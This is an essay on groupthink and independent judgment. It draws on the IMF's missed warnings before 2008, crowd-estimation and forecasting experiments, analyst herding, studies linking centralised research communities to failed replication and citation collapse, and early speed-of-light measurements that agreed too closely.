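Many IMF staff did not feel free to express dissenting views. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career". Others said that opinions tended to drift towards the middle, and that staff were not penalised for wrong assessments if they had conformed. These incentives resemble those in Scharfstein and Stein's model, where it is safer to be wrong with others than alone. Most of the staff who answered a survey about research at the Fund said that their conclusions had to align with the Fund's views.

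Staff also doubted that management would support them in a dispute with a powerful government. Those working on the United States reported no overt pressure to change their message, but many people at the Fund believed there were limits on how far they could criticise its largest shareholders. In rare cases, governments had asked the Fund to replace particular members of a visiting team, and staff across the Fund knew about these requests. Turnover was also high, and staff who were new to a country with a complex financial system were reluctant to raise difficult issues on their first visit.

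### What the inquiry could not prove

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office acknowledged that the causes it listed were closely connected and that its view of their relative importance rested on "subjective judgments". From interviews, surveys and documents, the evaluators could show that departments failed to share information. But they had no otherwise similar institution with fewer silos to compare with the IMF, so they could not show that the Fund would have issued a warning if its departments had shared what they knew.

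Most of the economics profession missed the crisis too. The evaluators say that economists in general lacked a suitable framework for linking the financial sector to the wider economy, and that excessive faith in models was widespread. Universities and central banks do not all have the Fund's departments, shareholders or career ladder, so if they made much the same mistake, the Fund's internal organisation may have mattered less than the ideas its economists shared with the rest of the field.

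Hindsight is as much a problem here as in the case studies of groupthink, because people investigating a banking crisis will mostly look for warnings about banks. The Fund's staff did warn of a different danger to the world economy. They feared that large trade and financial imbalances between countries would lead to a disorderly fall in the dollar. If that had happened, the same people in the same departments might have looked farsighted. Staff interviewed after a failure may also find it easier to recall fearing for their careers than to admit they had seen nothing to worry about.

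Comparing the Fund's treatment of different countries is more informative. The Fund warned about some emerging economies, although it had relatively little data on them, and its teams seemed more comfortable giving harsh assessments to smaller countries. The evaluators describe the silos as a long-standing problem throughout the institution, so silos alone are unlikely to explain why staff were more alert to danger in emerging economies than in rich ones. The belief that rich countries were safe and deference to their officials explain it better. The comparison is imperfect, because crises in emerging economies were more familiar and staff may have known better what to look for.

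After the crisis, the Fund began replacing its briefing papers with shorter policy notes, which departments would discuss earlier. In 2011 the evaluators thought it was too soon to judge how this was working. Earlier discussion should make it easier for departments to influence each other's analysis before they settle on a view. It would do less to correct a mistake that all the departments shared, which someone with a different background would be more likely to catch.

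## What happens when forecasters see each other's forecasts

Researchers can show some forecasters their colleagues' forecasts, hide them from others, and score everyone against what happened. They can't test in the same way whether the IMF would have forecast better before 2008 if its departments had talked sooner. The results of these experiments look contradictory, partly because some researchers score individuals and others score the group's average.

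### Five guesses in Zurich

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) describes 12 sessions in Zurich with 12 students in each. The students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities, such as the length of the Swiss-Italian border and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every answer within 40 per cent of the truth. After each round, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everybody's answers on another two, and nothing about the others' answers on the remaining two.

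Most of the first guesses were too low, but a few were enormous. The average guess for murders was 838, but the true figure was 198. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which is less affected by very high guesses. For murders, it was 174.

In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, when students saw other people's answers, their own converged and they became more confident than students who saw none. The group's error hardly changed. The researchers also sorted each group's 12 answers and gave the group a score of 6 if half the answers were on each side of the truth, and 0 if the truth lay outside their range. Seeing others' answers lowered this score by about one point. A minister who used the range of opinions as a guide would therefore have been more likely to find the truth near its edge or outside it.

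The group's average did not get worse, although the paper's title suggests that accuracy suffered. Lorenz and colleagues say in a footnote that the average improved slightly. They attribute this to having shown students the ordinary average, which was usually far too high and so pulled low guesses up towards the truth.

The individual students must also have become more accurate on average, because the diversity prediction theorem implies that average individual error falls when diversity falls and crowd error stays the same. The typical student therefore had some reason to feel more confident. But outsiders were worse off, because they could no longer use the spread of opinion to judge how wrong the group might be.

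Some of the convergence may have started before the students saw each other's answers. Their first guesses varied less on questions where they knew the others would see their answers, perhaps because nobody wanted to give an outlandish number in public.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which reproduces the Zurich results in a mathematical model, concludes that whether influence helps depends on how accurate and how varied the group is at the start. On the murder question, where the correct answer is 198, a group whose typical guess is 174 gains from a small push upwards, but a push of more than 48 would leave it further from the answer than before.

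### Who revises, and whom they see

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found a more favourable result when they controlled who saw whose answers. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In decentralised networks, everyone saw the answers of the same number of others. In centralised networks, a few people had a large share of the connections. A control group revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. The average became more accurate in the decentralised networks, even though the answers grew more alike. In the centralised networks, the average moved towards the central members' answers, whether those were right or wrong.

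Suppose the true value is 100, and three forecasters, Ann, Bob and Cara, guess 100, 110 and 150. Their average is 120. If all three move the same fraction of the way towards 120, the average stays at 120. It changes only if some of them move a larger fraction of the way than others.

| How far each person moves towards 120 | New guesses | New average |
|---|---|---|
| All move half the way | 110, 115, 135 | 120 |
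| Ann and Bob move 20 per cent, Cara 60 per cent | 104, 112, 132 | 116 |
| Ann and Bob move 60 per cent, Cara 20 per cent | 112, 116, 144 | 124 |

The group's average becomes more accurate when its less accurate members revise more, because those who revise less end up with more weight in the average. If the three forecasters keep revising in the same proportions until they agree, they settle on about 111 in the second case and 132 in the third.

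In a centralised network, a forecaster's influence depends on position as well as stubbornness. Suppose Ann forecasts 100, Bob 110 and Cara 150. Ann and Bob see only Cara's forecast, Cara sees both of theirs, and everyone moves halfway towards the average of the forecasts they see. The group's average rises from 120 to 127.5. If Ann is at the centre instead, it falls to 115. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) calls centralisation the key network property for the wisdom of crowds.

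Becker and colleagues found that people with larger errors tended to revise more. This is plausible for ordinary estimation questions, because people who have no idea how many sweets are in a jar usually know they have no idea. But *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* describes an experiment in which people repeatedly shared and updated their answers to questions with a tempting wrong answer. Many were confidently wrong from the start, and exchanging answers made this worse.

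Experts who hold firm, such as the highly cited grant reviewers whom Teplitskiy and colleagues studied, may likewise be no better judges than those who change their minds. The same doubt applies to the proposal in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* to base group estimates on the people who resist influence. This should work well where those people tend to be right, but an organiser can check that only with questions whose answers are already known.

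*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* tries to reconcile the conflicting experiments by arguing that the shape of the distribution of first guesses also matters. When guesses are skewed, like those in Zurich, the typical guess is too low and the average is too high, so people who move towards the average may pass the true value on the way.

### Blind forecasts on Estimize

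Forecasting company earnings is a more realistic test than answering trivia questions. On the website Estimize, professional analysts, students and others forecast companies' earnings per share, and the site publishes the average as its consensus. Until late 2015, users could open a page showing the current consensus and everyone's forecasts before making their own.

Zhi Da and Xing Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, first used the site's records to see who had looked at this page. But people who look may differ from people who don't, for example by having less information of their own. So in 2015 Da and Huang worked with Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from randomly chosen people. They matched each blind forecast with one that another user made within a day with the page visible. The blind users could then open the page and revise their forecasts, and Da and Huang compared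 the same users' forecasts before and after seeing the page for 13 companies.

| Comparison | Individual forecasts | Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Users chose whether to look (about 2,100 earnings reports) | Those who looked had the lower average error in 54% of cases | Those who had not looked had the better consensus in 59% |
| Chance decided who could look (103 reports) | Those who could look were about 0.2 cents more accurate | The blind consensus was better in 62 cases |
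| Same users before and after looking (13 reports) | Average error fell in 10 cases | The consensus got worse in 10 cases |

In all three comparisons, seeing other people's forecasts made each forecaster slightly more accurate but their average slightly less accurate, because it reduced the diversity of the forecasts more than it reduced individual error. The government survey had the same effect on the geologists.

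The effect on the consensus is less certain than Da and Huang suggest. They give a probability below 0.0001 that the blind consensus would win 62 of 103 comparisons by luck, but a simple sign test gives about 0.02. Counting wins also exaggerates the differences for the 13 companies, since in most cases the consensus moved by less than half a cent. The largest change was an improvement of 2.9 cents for the drug company Gilead after forecasters had seen each other's forecasts, and over all 13 companies the gains and losses almost exactly cancel.

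A change Estimize made in November 2015 provides better evidence. The site began hiding other users' forecasts until people had made their own. Its consensus had beaten Wall Street's 57 per cent of the time before the change, and it did so 64 per cent of the time for the same companies over the following year. Other things about the site may have changed too, but the improvement also appeared when Da and Huang compared reports with similar numbers of forecasts. The improvement was smallest for companies with more than 30 forecasts, where it could have been due to chance.

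Blind users were not fully independent, since they could still see Wall Street's consensus. They also gave their own information too much weight. Da and Huang's estimates imply that this weight was about 1.7 times what would have made their own forecasts most accurate, compared with 1.2 times for users who had looked at others' forecasts. This overconfidence made individual forecasts somewhat less accurate, but it brought more private information into the users' consensus.

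Estimize also had something like a centralised network. Da and Huang ranked users by how often others viewed their forecasts, giving more weight to views from people who were themselves often viewed. The highest-ranked, or most influential, users were no more accurate than the rest, but people who had seen their forecasts gave less weight to their own information. If influential users were more optimistic than the consensus while a company's share price was falling, the final consensus tended to be less accurate.

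### Whether professional analysts copy one another

Professional analysts publish forecasts under their own names, so they have careers to protect as well as colleagues to learn from. Their forecasts are often similar, which may be because they copy each other or because they read the same company statements. Analysts may also look at the consensus in order to stand out from it, so forecasts that differ widely are not necessarily independent.

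Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, devised a test that uses the direction of analysts' errors instead of their similarity. Suppose the consensus forecast is earnings of $1.00 a share, and an analyst's research leads her to think earnings are equally likely to fall above or below $1.10. If she publishes $1.10, her forecast will be too high half the time. If she publishes $1.05 to stay near her colleagues, earnings will usually exceed her forecast. If she exaggerates her disagreement and publishes $1.20, earnings will usually fall below it.

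Bernhardt and colleagues measured how often forecasts above the consensus were higher than actual earnings and how often forecasts below it were lower, then averaged the two rates. An average below one half indicates herding, and one above one half indicates exaggeration. Shared information does not distort the test, because twenty honest analysts who all publish $1.10 should still be too high half the time. An unexpected recession would make forecasts above the consensus too high more often, but it would also make those below it too low less often, so averaging largely removes its effect.

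They found no herding. Instead, analysts published forecasts that were too far from the consensus in the direction of their own information. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2008) applied the same test in Germany and found the same thing.

Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen offered an explanation in 2006. In a contest where only the best forecaster wins, a forecaster can gain by differing from the others. Suppose ten analysts all forecast $1.00, have a 40 per cent chance of being closest, and would share the prize. Each can expect 4 per cent of it. An analyst who alone forecasts $1.10 can expect 20 per cent, despite having only a 20 per cent chance of being closest. Ottaviani and Sørensen also considered forecasters who simply want to look well informed. These forecasters have reason to shift their forecasts towards what people already expect. Concern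 for reputation can therefore push analysts towards the consensus or away from it.

Other researchers have found signs of herding. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests a prediction from game theory that if analysts want to match one another, their forecasts should be closer together when more of them follow a company. It uses mergers of brokerage firms, which change the number of analysts for reasons that have little to do with the company's earnings, and the results support an incentive to herd. This is hard to reconcile with Bernhardt and colleagues' finding, though they tested for bias in the forecasts, whereas the merger study inferred motives from how the spread of forecasts changed with the number of analysts.

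Whether analysts herd may also depend on their circumstances. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports that they herd strongly after changing employer, possibly because the new workplace is unfamiliar, but finds no significant overall effect on their accuracy. *Balancing Act* examines analysts who have less access than their rivals to private information about a company. When these analysts herd, their forecasts become more accurate but investors react less to them. This resembles the Estimize result, since a forecast close to those already published may be accurate but give investors little new information.

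### Teams in a forecasting tournament

Users of Estimize saw one another's numbers but did not have to explain them. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar and colleagues tested what happens when forecasters can also exchange reasons. They led one of five university groups competing in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. Over two years, their volunteers estimated the probabilities of 199 outcomes, such as Silvio Berlusconi losing office in Italy before 2012.

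In the first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to join an online team of up to 25. Some people in each condition also received about 45 minutes of training in probability. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't.

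These are the average scores for forecasts made in the last week before a question closed:

| First year | No training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Alone, but shown others' forecasts | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| In a team | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Teams forecast better than people who saw only other people's forecasts, who in turn did better than people working alone. In a question's first week, however, teams were barely ahead of those who saw only the forecasts. Without training, both groups scored 0.42. With probability training, teams scored 0.35 and the other group 0.36. The teams' advantage grew as news came in, which suggests that they gained from sharing it.

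Team members posted news articles, explained their forecasts and criticised one another's reasoning. Their website did not systematically display teammates' forecasts, so copying a forecast took more effort than reading an argument. People in a herd adopt a number without learning why anyone chose it, whereas a team member who read an article could judge whether it was relevant and change her forecast because of what she had learned. Members who commented more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), though diligent people may both comment more and forecast better.

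Besides talking to each other, teams received extra training in demanding good evidence and giving constructive criticism, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of conversation from the effect of that training. Teams also updated their forecasts slightly more often, but this did not account for their lead.

Mellers and colleagues write that their results "strongly disconfirm" the expectations of theorists who favour independence. This claim is too strong, because they scored individual forecasters. Those theorists mostly claim that independence improves the average of many forecasts, and on Estimize individual forecasts became more accurate while their average became less accurate. A fair test would compare a team's average forecast with the average from an equal number of people working alone. According to *Forecasting Tournaments*, the project as a whole beat the simple average of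 the crowd, but it used training, prediction markets, elite teams and better methods of combining forecasts as well as ordinary teams.

Shared reasoning can also make everyone confident in the same wrong answer. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coastguard officer. Trained teams averaged a score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One question is weak evidence, though, since a good forecaster should sometimes give low odds to things that then happen.

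In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 people with the most accurate earlier forecasts, called superforecasters, into five teams. In the last week of a question, these teams scored 0.07 (lower is better), compared with 0.16 for ordinary teams. Their members made 7.8 forecasts per question, while ordinary team members made 1.6. No comparable group of top performers worked alone, so it is unclear how much of the teams' success came from working together.

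### Private estimates before discussion

Forecasters can get some of the benefits of both independence and exchange by writing down their estimates before they see anyone else's. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, and a coordinator sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, often with reasons. They then answer again, sometimes for several rounds. In a later variant, the IDEA protocol, experts discuss their reasons openly between two private rounds. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also collected individual forecasts before its teams began to talk.

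Anonymity removes some of the pressure to agree with senior colleagues. If the experts later converge, the organiser can use the first-round record to see what they thought beforehand and average the original answers as well. Once the outcome is known, the organiser can score the original and revised answers to see whether the exchange helped.

The results depend heavily on what the experts learn between rounds. In Zurich, the procedure for students who saw only the group's average resembled a Delphi exercise, except that they didn't see the reasons behind the answers. The experiment with tricky questions also used a procedure similar to Delphi, and its participants became more attached to confident mistakes.

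In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which people made private estimates before and after a group discussion. They asked an audience of 5,180 people eight questions, such as how tall the Eiffel Tower is, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then split into groups of five, which had one minute each to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

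The average of four groups' answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of the first answers from 1,400 people. When people answered again on questions their groups had not discussed, the error fell by less than 3 per cent. The researchers also tried seven rules for combining members' first answers, including taking the median and giving more weight to confident people, but none matched the groups' accuracy.

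Discussion made answers within each group more alike but increased the differences between groups. The researchers could therefore reduce the error by a further 26 per cent, on average, by taking revised answers from people in different groups instead of the same one. This is another case where semi-separate groups did well.

Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but notes that a minute is a short time for five people to discuss anything, and that the live format gives little insight into what the groups did. Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, addressed the second point by moving the experiment to text chatrooms, where they could read the conversations. Their team includes Navajas, so this is not an independent replication. In 125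 groups of four, the groups' agreed answers had about 39 per cent less error than the average of members' first answers.

Some groups compared their numbers and settled on something in between. Others worked out a new answer by breaking the question into parts. To estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, a group might compare it to a building of 100 storeys, each 3.5 metres high, and arrive at 350 metres, which is 20 metres too high. Groups that broke questions into parts more often were more accurate, though the correlation was only 0.2. They had not started with better guesses, which makes it less likely that they were simply cleverer.

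Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues then randomly assigned some of 60 new groups to break the questions down and others to combine their first estimates. The groups that broke the questions down were more accurate. In a third study, with 160 people, breaking questions down worked better in groups than for individuals alone, perhaps because group members can easily spot each other's bad assumptions about, for example, the height of a storey.

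## Replication and collapse in tightly connected research fields

Most scientific findings never face a test like an election, which shows within months whether a forecast was right. Few scientists repeat other people's experiments, because doing so is expensive and wins little credit. Researchers who want to know whether close-knit fields make more mistakes therefore need other ways to find out who was right. They have tried using experiments run by robots, what later happened to popular subjects and, in physics, the results of better instruments.

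### Checking published claims with robots

In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) tested claims about how drugs and other chemicals affect genes, such as the claim that benzo(a)pyrene makes the gene SLC22A3 less active. They took the claims from a database of findings in journal articles and compared them with results from LINCS L1000, an American research programme that used robots to expose cells to thousands of substances and record changes in gene activity. The programme had tested 51,292 of the claims, which came from 3,363 articles.

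A claim counted as replicated if the robots found a change in the same direction as the claim, whatever its size. With only two possible directions, about half the claims would match by chance, and 55.6 per cent matched. Many substances affect a gene only in certain cells or at certain doses, so Danchev and colleagues then focused on the 41 per cent of claims for which the robots found a consistent effect, and 60.4 per cent of these matched.

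Claims that had at least three supporting papers did better than the rest:

| Support in the literature | Typical number of supporting papers | Replicated more often than chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 19.0% |
| Moderate | 2 | 16.2% |
| High | 3 | 34.5% |
| Very high | 7 | 45.5% |

The percentages make replication look more impressive than it was. The 19 per cent for claims with low support means they matched about 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. Claims with high or very high support matched 72 per cent of the time. A second supporting paper made no visible difference, and 89 per cent of all claims had only one supporting paper.

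The robots' results could also be wrong. The robots measured the activity of 978 genes directly, and the programme used those measurements to estimate the activity of about 9,200 others. But random errors of this kind should make all the claims look less reliable, whoever made them. The robots' results were useful because no research community had decided which of them to publish.

### When teams confirm themselves

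When two papers on the same claim shared an author, they agreed on the direction of the effect 98.9 per cent of the time (2,486 of 2,514 pairs). Papers by separate teams agreed 88.9 per cent of the time (18,527 of 20,846 pairs), so they disagreed about ten times as often.

Claims from overlapping teams matched the robots' results less often than other claims did, which suggests that the extra agreement between these teams was not a sign of accuracy. Some of that agreement could still be harmless, because a laboratory that uses the same cells and doses twice ought to get the same result twice.

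Danchev and colleagues took 2,493 claims that had support from several papers and a consistent effect in the robot-generated data. For each pair of papers on a claim, they divided the number of shared authors by the number of different authors across both papers. If two papers have five authors each and share two, they have eight different authors and an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25. A claim's independence score is 1 minus the average overlap of all its pairs. The researchers calculated similar scores for the techniques the papers mentioned and the earlier work they cited. They also used a Gini coefficient to measure centralisation, or how far a few authors dominated the papers on a claim.

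| Feature of the supporting papers | Odds ratio for replication | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Independent authors | 6.3 | 4.1 to 9.8 |
| Independent methods | 6.3 | 3.4 to 11.5 |
| Independent references | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Centralisation | 0.36 | 0.27 to 0.48 |

Each odds ratio compares the highest score in the sample with the lowest, so typical claims differ less. If a claim with the lowest score for independent authors had a 40 per cent chance of replicating, an odds ratio of 6.3 would give a claim with the highest score an 81 per cent chance.

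Papers with the same authors also tend to use similar methods and cite similar work, so the data cannot show which kind of overlap matters most. When Danchev and colleagues put all the measures into one model, centralisation and the amount of published support explained most of the pattern. They predicted that when a few scientists dominated the research on a claim, even many supporting papers left it about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper. This fits the idea of an effective number of experts.

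Two papers supplied 796 of the 2,493 claims, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The statistical model treated each claim as separate evidence, so the real uncertainty is greater than the intervals in the table show. When Danchev and colleagues left out those 796 claims, centralisation still predicted failure, with an odds ratio of 0.43.

These results also do not directly test Zollman's model, in which seeing colleagues' data can stop researchers from experimenting, because the separate teams in this sample could read one another's papers. They differed from the overlapping teams in their members and often in their methods.

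If each paper were right 72 per cent of the time and errors were unrelated, two papers would agree about 60 per cent of the time (0.72² + 0.28²). Even the separate teams agreed more often than that. Danchev and colleagues suspect that scientists tend not to publish results that contradict the literature, which would hide contrary evidence even more thoroughly than the failure to cite it did in research on muscle disease. But the papers may also be right more often than the robots' imperfect measurements suggest.

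### Whether independence improves the findings

The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the correlation but questioned its cause in a blog post, *Will decentralised collaboration increase the robustness of scientific findings in biomedical research?* Outside laboratories may be more interested in repeating results that hold up widely, in which case the correlation could arise even if independence does not make findings more robust. A reviewer for the journal had also asked Danchev and colleagues not to imply that centralised communities cause unreliable findings. In the published discussion they describe the link as an association, but in the abstract they still suggest that policies that encourage decentralised collaboration will make findings more robust.

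James Evans, one of the paper's authors, replied to Gelman that outside laboratories cannot know which claims are right before they start. He thought it more likely that the laboratories behind a claim refuse to publish results that contradict it. Valentin Danchev added that if overlapping teams had been left with the weaker claims, they should have published some conflicting results, but they almost never did.

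Evans's reply does not fully answer the objection, because outside laboratories do not need to know anything in advance. Suppose they test 100 true claims and 100 false ones, get positive results for 80 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones, and publish only the positive results. Of the 110 claims that now have independent support, 73 per cent are true, compared with half of those tested. The share is higher because more of the true claims received outside support, even though nobody's experiments became more accurate.

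Danchev and colleagues' data suggest that something like this happens. The first paper on a claim matched the robots' results 72 per cent of the time if the claim later gained high or very high support, and 60 per cent of the time if the claim had low support. Nearly all the low-support claims rested on a single paper.

The cause hardly matters to a doctor deciding whether to believe a claim, since support from separate teams is a good sign either way. It matters more to a funding agency, because breaking up a successful collaboration might not improve its results. Paying an unconnected laboratory to repeat its studies would help to show which results are reliable.

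### Subjects that stay inside one network

Most biomedical findings have not been tested by robotic experiments. In *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025) looked at who cites a subject for warning signs of collapse. They studied 28,504 subfields, each made up of a paper by a leading scientist and the papers that the PubMed database lists as similar to it.

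A computer program placed each paper in two mathematical spaces, one social and one scientific. Papers are close together in social space if their authors belong to the same network of collaborators, and in scientific space if they deal with related subjects. The diffusion index is the average distance between a subfield's papers and the papers that have cited them in the past two years, calculated separately for each space. If only the authors' regular collaborators cite a subfield, its social diffusion is low. If cancer researchers start to cite work on heart cells, the scientific diffusion of that work rises.

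Kang and colleagues defined a collapse as an unusually steep fall in a subfield's yearly citations over two years. They compared each two-year change with the usual changes in the same subfield and counted only the worst 0.5 per cent of all changes. If a subfield's changes averaged a gain of 10 citations with a standard deviation of 50, it would have to lose more than about 120 citations to qualify. Later changes also had to stay below the subfield's average, so a brief dip did not count. Each subfield had many years in which it could collapse, and 4,480 subfields, or 16 per cent, did so at some point.

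Low diffusion often preceded a collapse. Twenty years after the paper that defined them, 77.5 per cent of subfields in the tenth with the least social diffusion had avoided a collapse, compared with 90.9 per cent in the tenth with the most and 86.3 per cent of those in between. After Kang and colleagues adjusted for factors such as size, growth and total citations, the odds of a collapse were 74 per cent higher for a subfield one standard deviation below average in social diffusion than for one a standard deviation above. Their estimates imply a difference of about 50 per cent for scientific diffusion.

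Kang and colleagues offer a reason why social diffusion matters more than diffusion across subjects. Good work may stay within one subject, since a breast cancer treatment is no worse if it doesn't help with heart disease. But if only the discoverers' associates build on a finding, others in the same area may have tried to use it and failed. They may also never have tried, and it is impossible to tell which from citation counts.

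### The cardiac stem cell case

The main example in the study is research on repairing damaged hearts. In the early 2000s, Piero Anversa and his collaborators reported that stem cells from the bone marrow or the heart could regenerate muscle after a heart attack. One of the group's papers, from 2002, had received 887 citations by the end of 2019, 55 per cent of them in its first five years. The papers that cited it later were no more socially or scientifically distant from it than those that cited it early.

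Kang and colleagues compared this with a paper from 2000 on cancer immunotherapy, which uses the immune system to fight tumours. That paper received only 12 per cent of its citations in its first five years, and they came from increasingly distant teams and subjects. The work contributed to the 2018 Nobel Prize in medicine.

Other laboratories could not reproduce the early heart results, and some published their failed attempts in 2004. Anversa had to leave Harvard in 2015. Three years later, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital recommended retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data. During their most productive years, Anversa and his collaborators had sat on the editorial boards of leading heart journals and on panels that reviewed government grants.

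Fraud explains part of this case. Other labs are likely to fail to replicate fabricated results, and exposure of the fraud would have reduced citations in an open field too. The group's influence may have delayed that exposure, since 14 years passed between the published failures to replicate and the recommended retractions, but a single case cannot show how long it would have taken elsewhere. Kang and colleagues also chose both papers knowing their outcomes, a weakness shared by many case studies of groupthink.

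Known fraud does not seem to explain the general pattern. Subfields with a retracted paper were not clearly more likely to collapse, and low diffusion still predicted collapse after Kang and colleagues controlled for retractions. Their analysis could not account for undiscovered fraud.

### What a fall in citations means

A collapse in citations does not show that a claim is false, because scientists also stop citing work on questions they have answered or methods they have replaced.

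A narrow readership can cause a sudden fall in citations even if all the research is sound. A hundred unconnected teams that cite a subfield will probably move on at different times, but if they belong to one network, a new fashion or the loss of a large grant could lead most of them to move on together. Low diffusion would then predict collapse because the readers' choices were correlated, whether or not their beliefs were wrong.

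Kang and colleagues found that subfields that collapsed were less likely to lead to clinical applications. This is some evidence that the collapses reflected more than changing fashion, but plenty of accurate basic research never reaches a clinic either.

A collapse can also harm people who did nothing wrong. When cardiac stem cell research lost its reputation, researchers who had used more rigorous methods suffered too. Across the collapsed subfields, people who had published there within two years of the collapse later wrote fewer papers than people who had entered earlier, though this may be because the earlier entrants were more established.

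More than 80 per cent of subfields still produced papers acknowledging new grants after they had collapsed. Kang and colleagues interpret this as funding being slow to follow scientific opinion, though some of the money may have paid for good research on an unfashionable subject. They also caution that small, dense networks may be necessary to start risky projects, so a funder who avoided every subject with low diffusion could stop a good idea early. More than three-quarters of the least diffused subfields had not collapsed after twenty years.

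Other studies of team structure also rely on citations. Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation*, analysed about 260 million papers and found that teams drawn from separate circles of past co-authors wrote slightly more "disruptive" papers. A paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the work it built on, which can happen even if the paper is wrong. The effect was very small, and their whole main model explained only 1.4 per cent of the variation.

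### After a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens when a field loses a leading member. It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, at an average age of 61. The study matches 3,076 narrow subfields, defined around papers from these scientists' last five years, with 31,142 subfields around papers by similar scientists who were still alive.

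Ira Herskowitz, for example, published a paper on yeast in *Science* in 1998 and died in 2003. One of the ten papers that Azoulay and colleagues matched with it was about hepatitis C. It appeared in the same journal and year, and its senior author received his doctorate within a year of when Herskowitz received his.

After a scientist died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to matched subfields, while the number by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. The increase was larger among papers that later became highly cited, at about 38 per cent for the most cited 1 per cent.

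The new contributors mostly came from other fields and were not the dead scientist's established rivals. They worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on different literature. Papers that cited no earlier work from the subfield became about 14 per cent more common, while those that did cite it did not increase.

This design supports a causal reading better than the comparisons by Danchev's and Kang's teams, because a promising finding may attract outsiders but would not cause a leading scientist's death. Publication trends in the two sets of subfields were also similar until the death, then diverged. Outsiders' output rose even after the 185 sudden deaths, so the result does not depend only on cases in which a long illness gave the scientist time to prepare a successor.

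Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leading scientists had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who died sat on a grant review panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge such prominent figures, since most of the newcomers entered after the deaths of especially accomplished scientists. Former collaborators could still limit entry, as fewer newcomers arrived where those collaborators formed a tight network or held positions with influence over funding and publication.

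These results are good evidence for selection, in which a field's members think alike partly because others never join. They do not show that the field had been wrong, because Azoulay and colleagues counted papers, grants and citations and did not test anyone's findings. A newcomer's paper may attract citations because it is original, or because the subfield needs a new leader. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the results to fields organised very differently from the life sciences, such as particle physics, where a few huge teams do much of the work.

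The three large biomedical studies are less independent than they look. Evans is an author of both the robot study and the diffusion study, and Kang and colleagues took their list of subfields from Azoulay and colleagues.

### Measurements that agreed too well

In physics, a much more precise measurement sometimes settles who was right. Isaac, in *Escape from Zanzibar*, describes what happened with the speed of light:

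| Source | Speed of light (km/s) | Uncertainty (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 |
| Birge's recommended value, 1942 | 299,776 | 4 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 |

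The values for the speed of light up to 1942 agree closely with one another, but all are about 17 to 22 km/s too low. The physicist Raymond Birge had recommended a value about four standard deviations from the correct one.

In 1957 Birge looked back at eight of the early results, which six investigators had obtained by four different methods. The results agreed about twice as closely as their stated errors implied they should. He argued that every precise experiment begins with many faults, and that the investigator looks for them until the result is close to the accepted value, then stops.

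Suppose an apparatus for measuring the speed of light has two faults, one that lowers the result by 25 km/s and another that lowers it by 17, and it first gives 299,750. Correcting the larger fault raises the result to 299,775. If the accepted value is 299,774, the investigator has no obvious reason to keep looking, and the other fault remains. Someone with a completely different apparatus can reach the same wrong answer by also stopping once the result is close to the accepted value.

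Support from several lines of inquiry is one of the best signs that a consensus is sound. It is a weaker sign when researchers know what answer to expect, because using different methods then gives much less protection against error.

Part of the correction to the accepted speed of light came from engineers. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided aircraft by radar found that the accepted value produced systematic errors in their distances. Carl Aslakson later noticed a similar discrepancy when he used radar for surveying. They all needed accurate distances for their work, so they could not simply rely on the accepted value.

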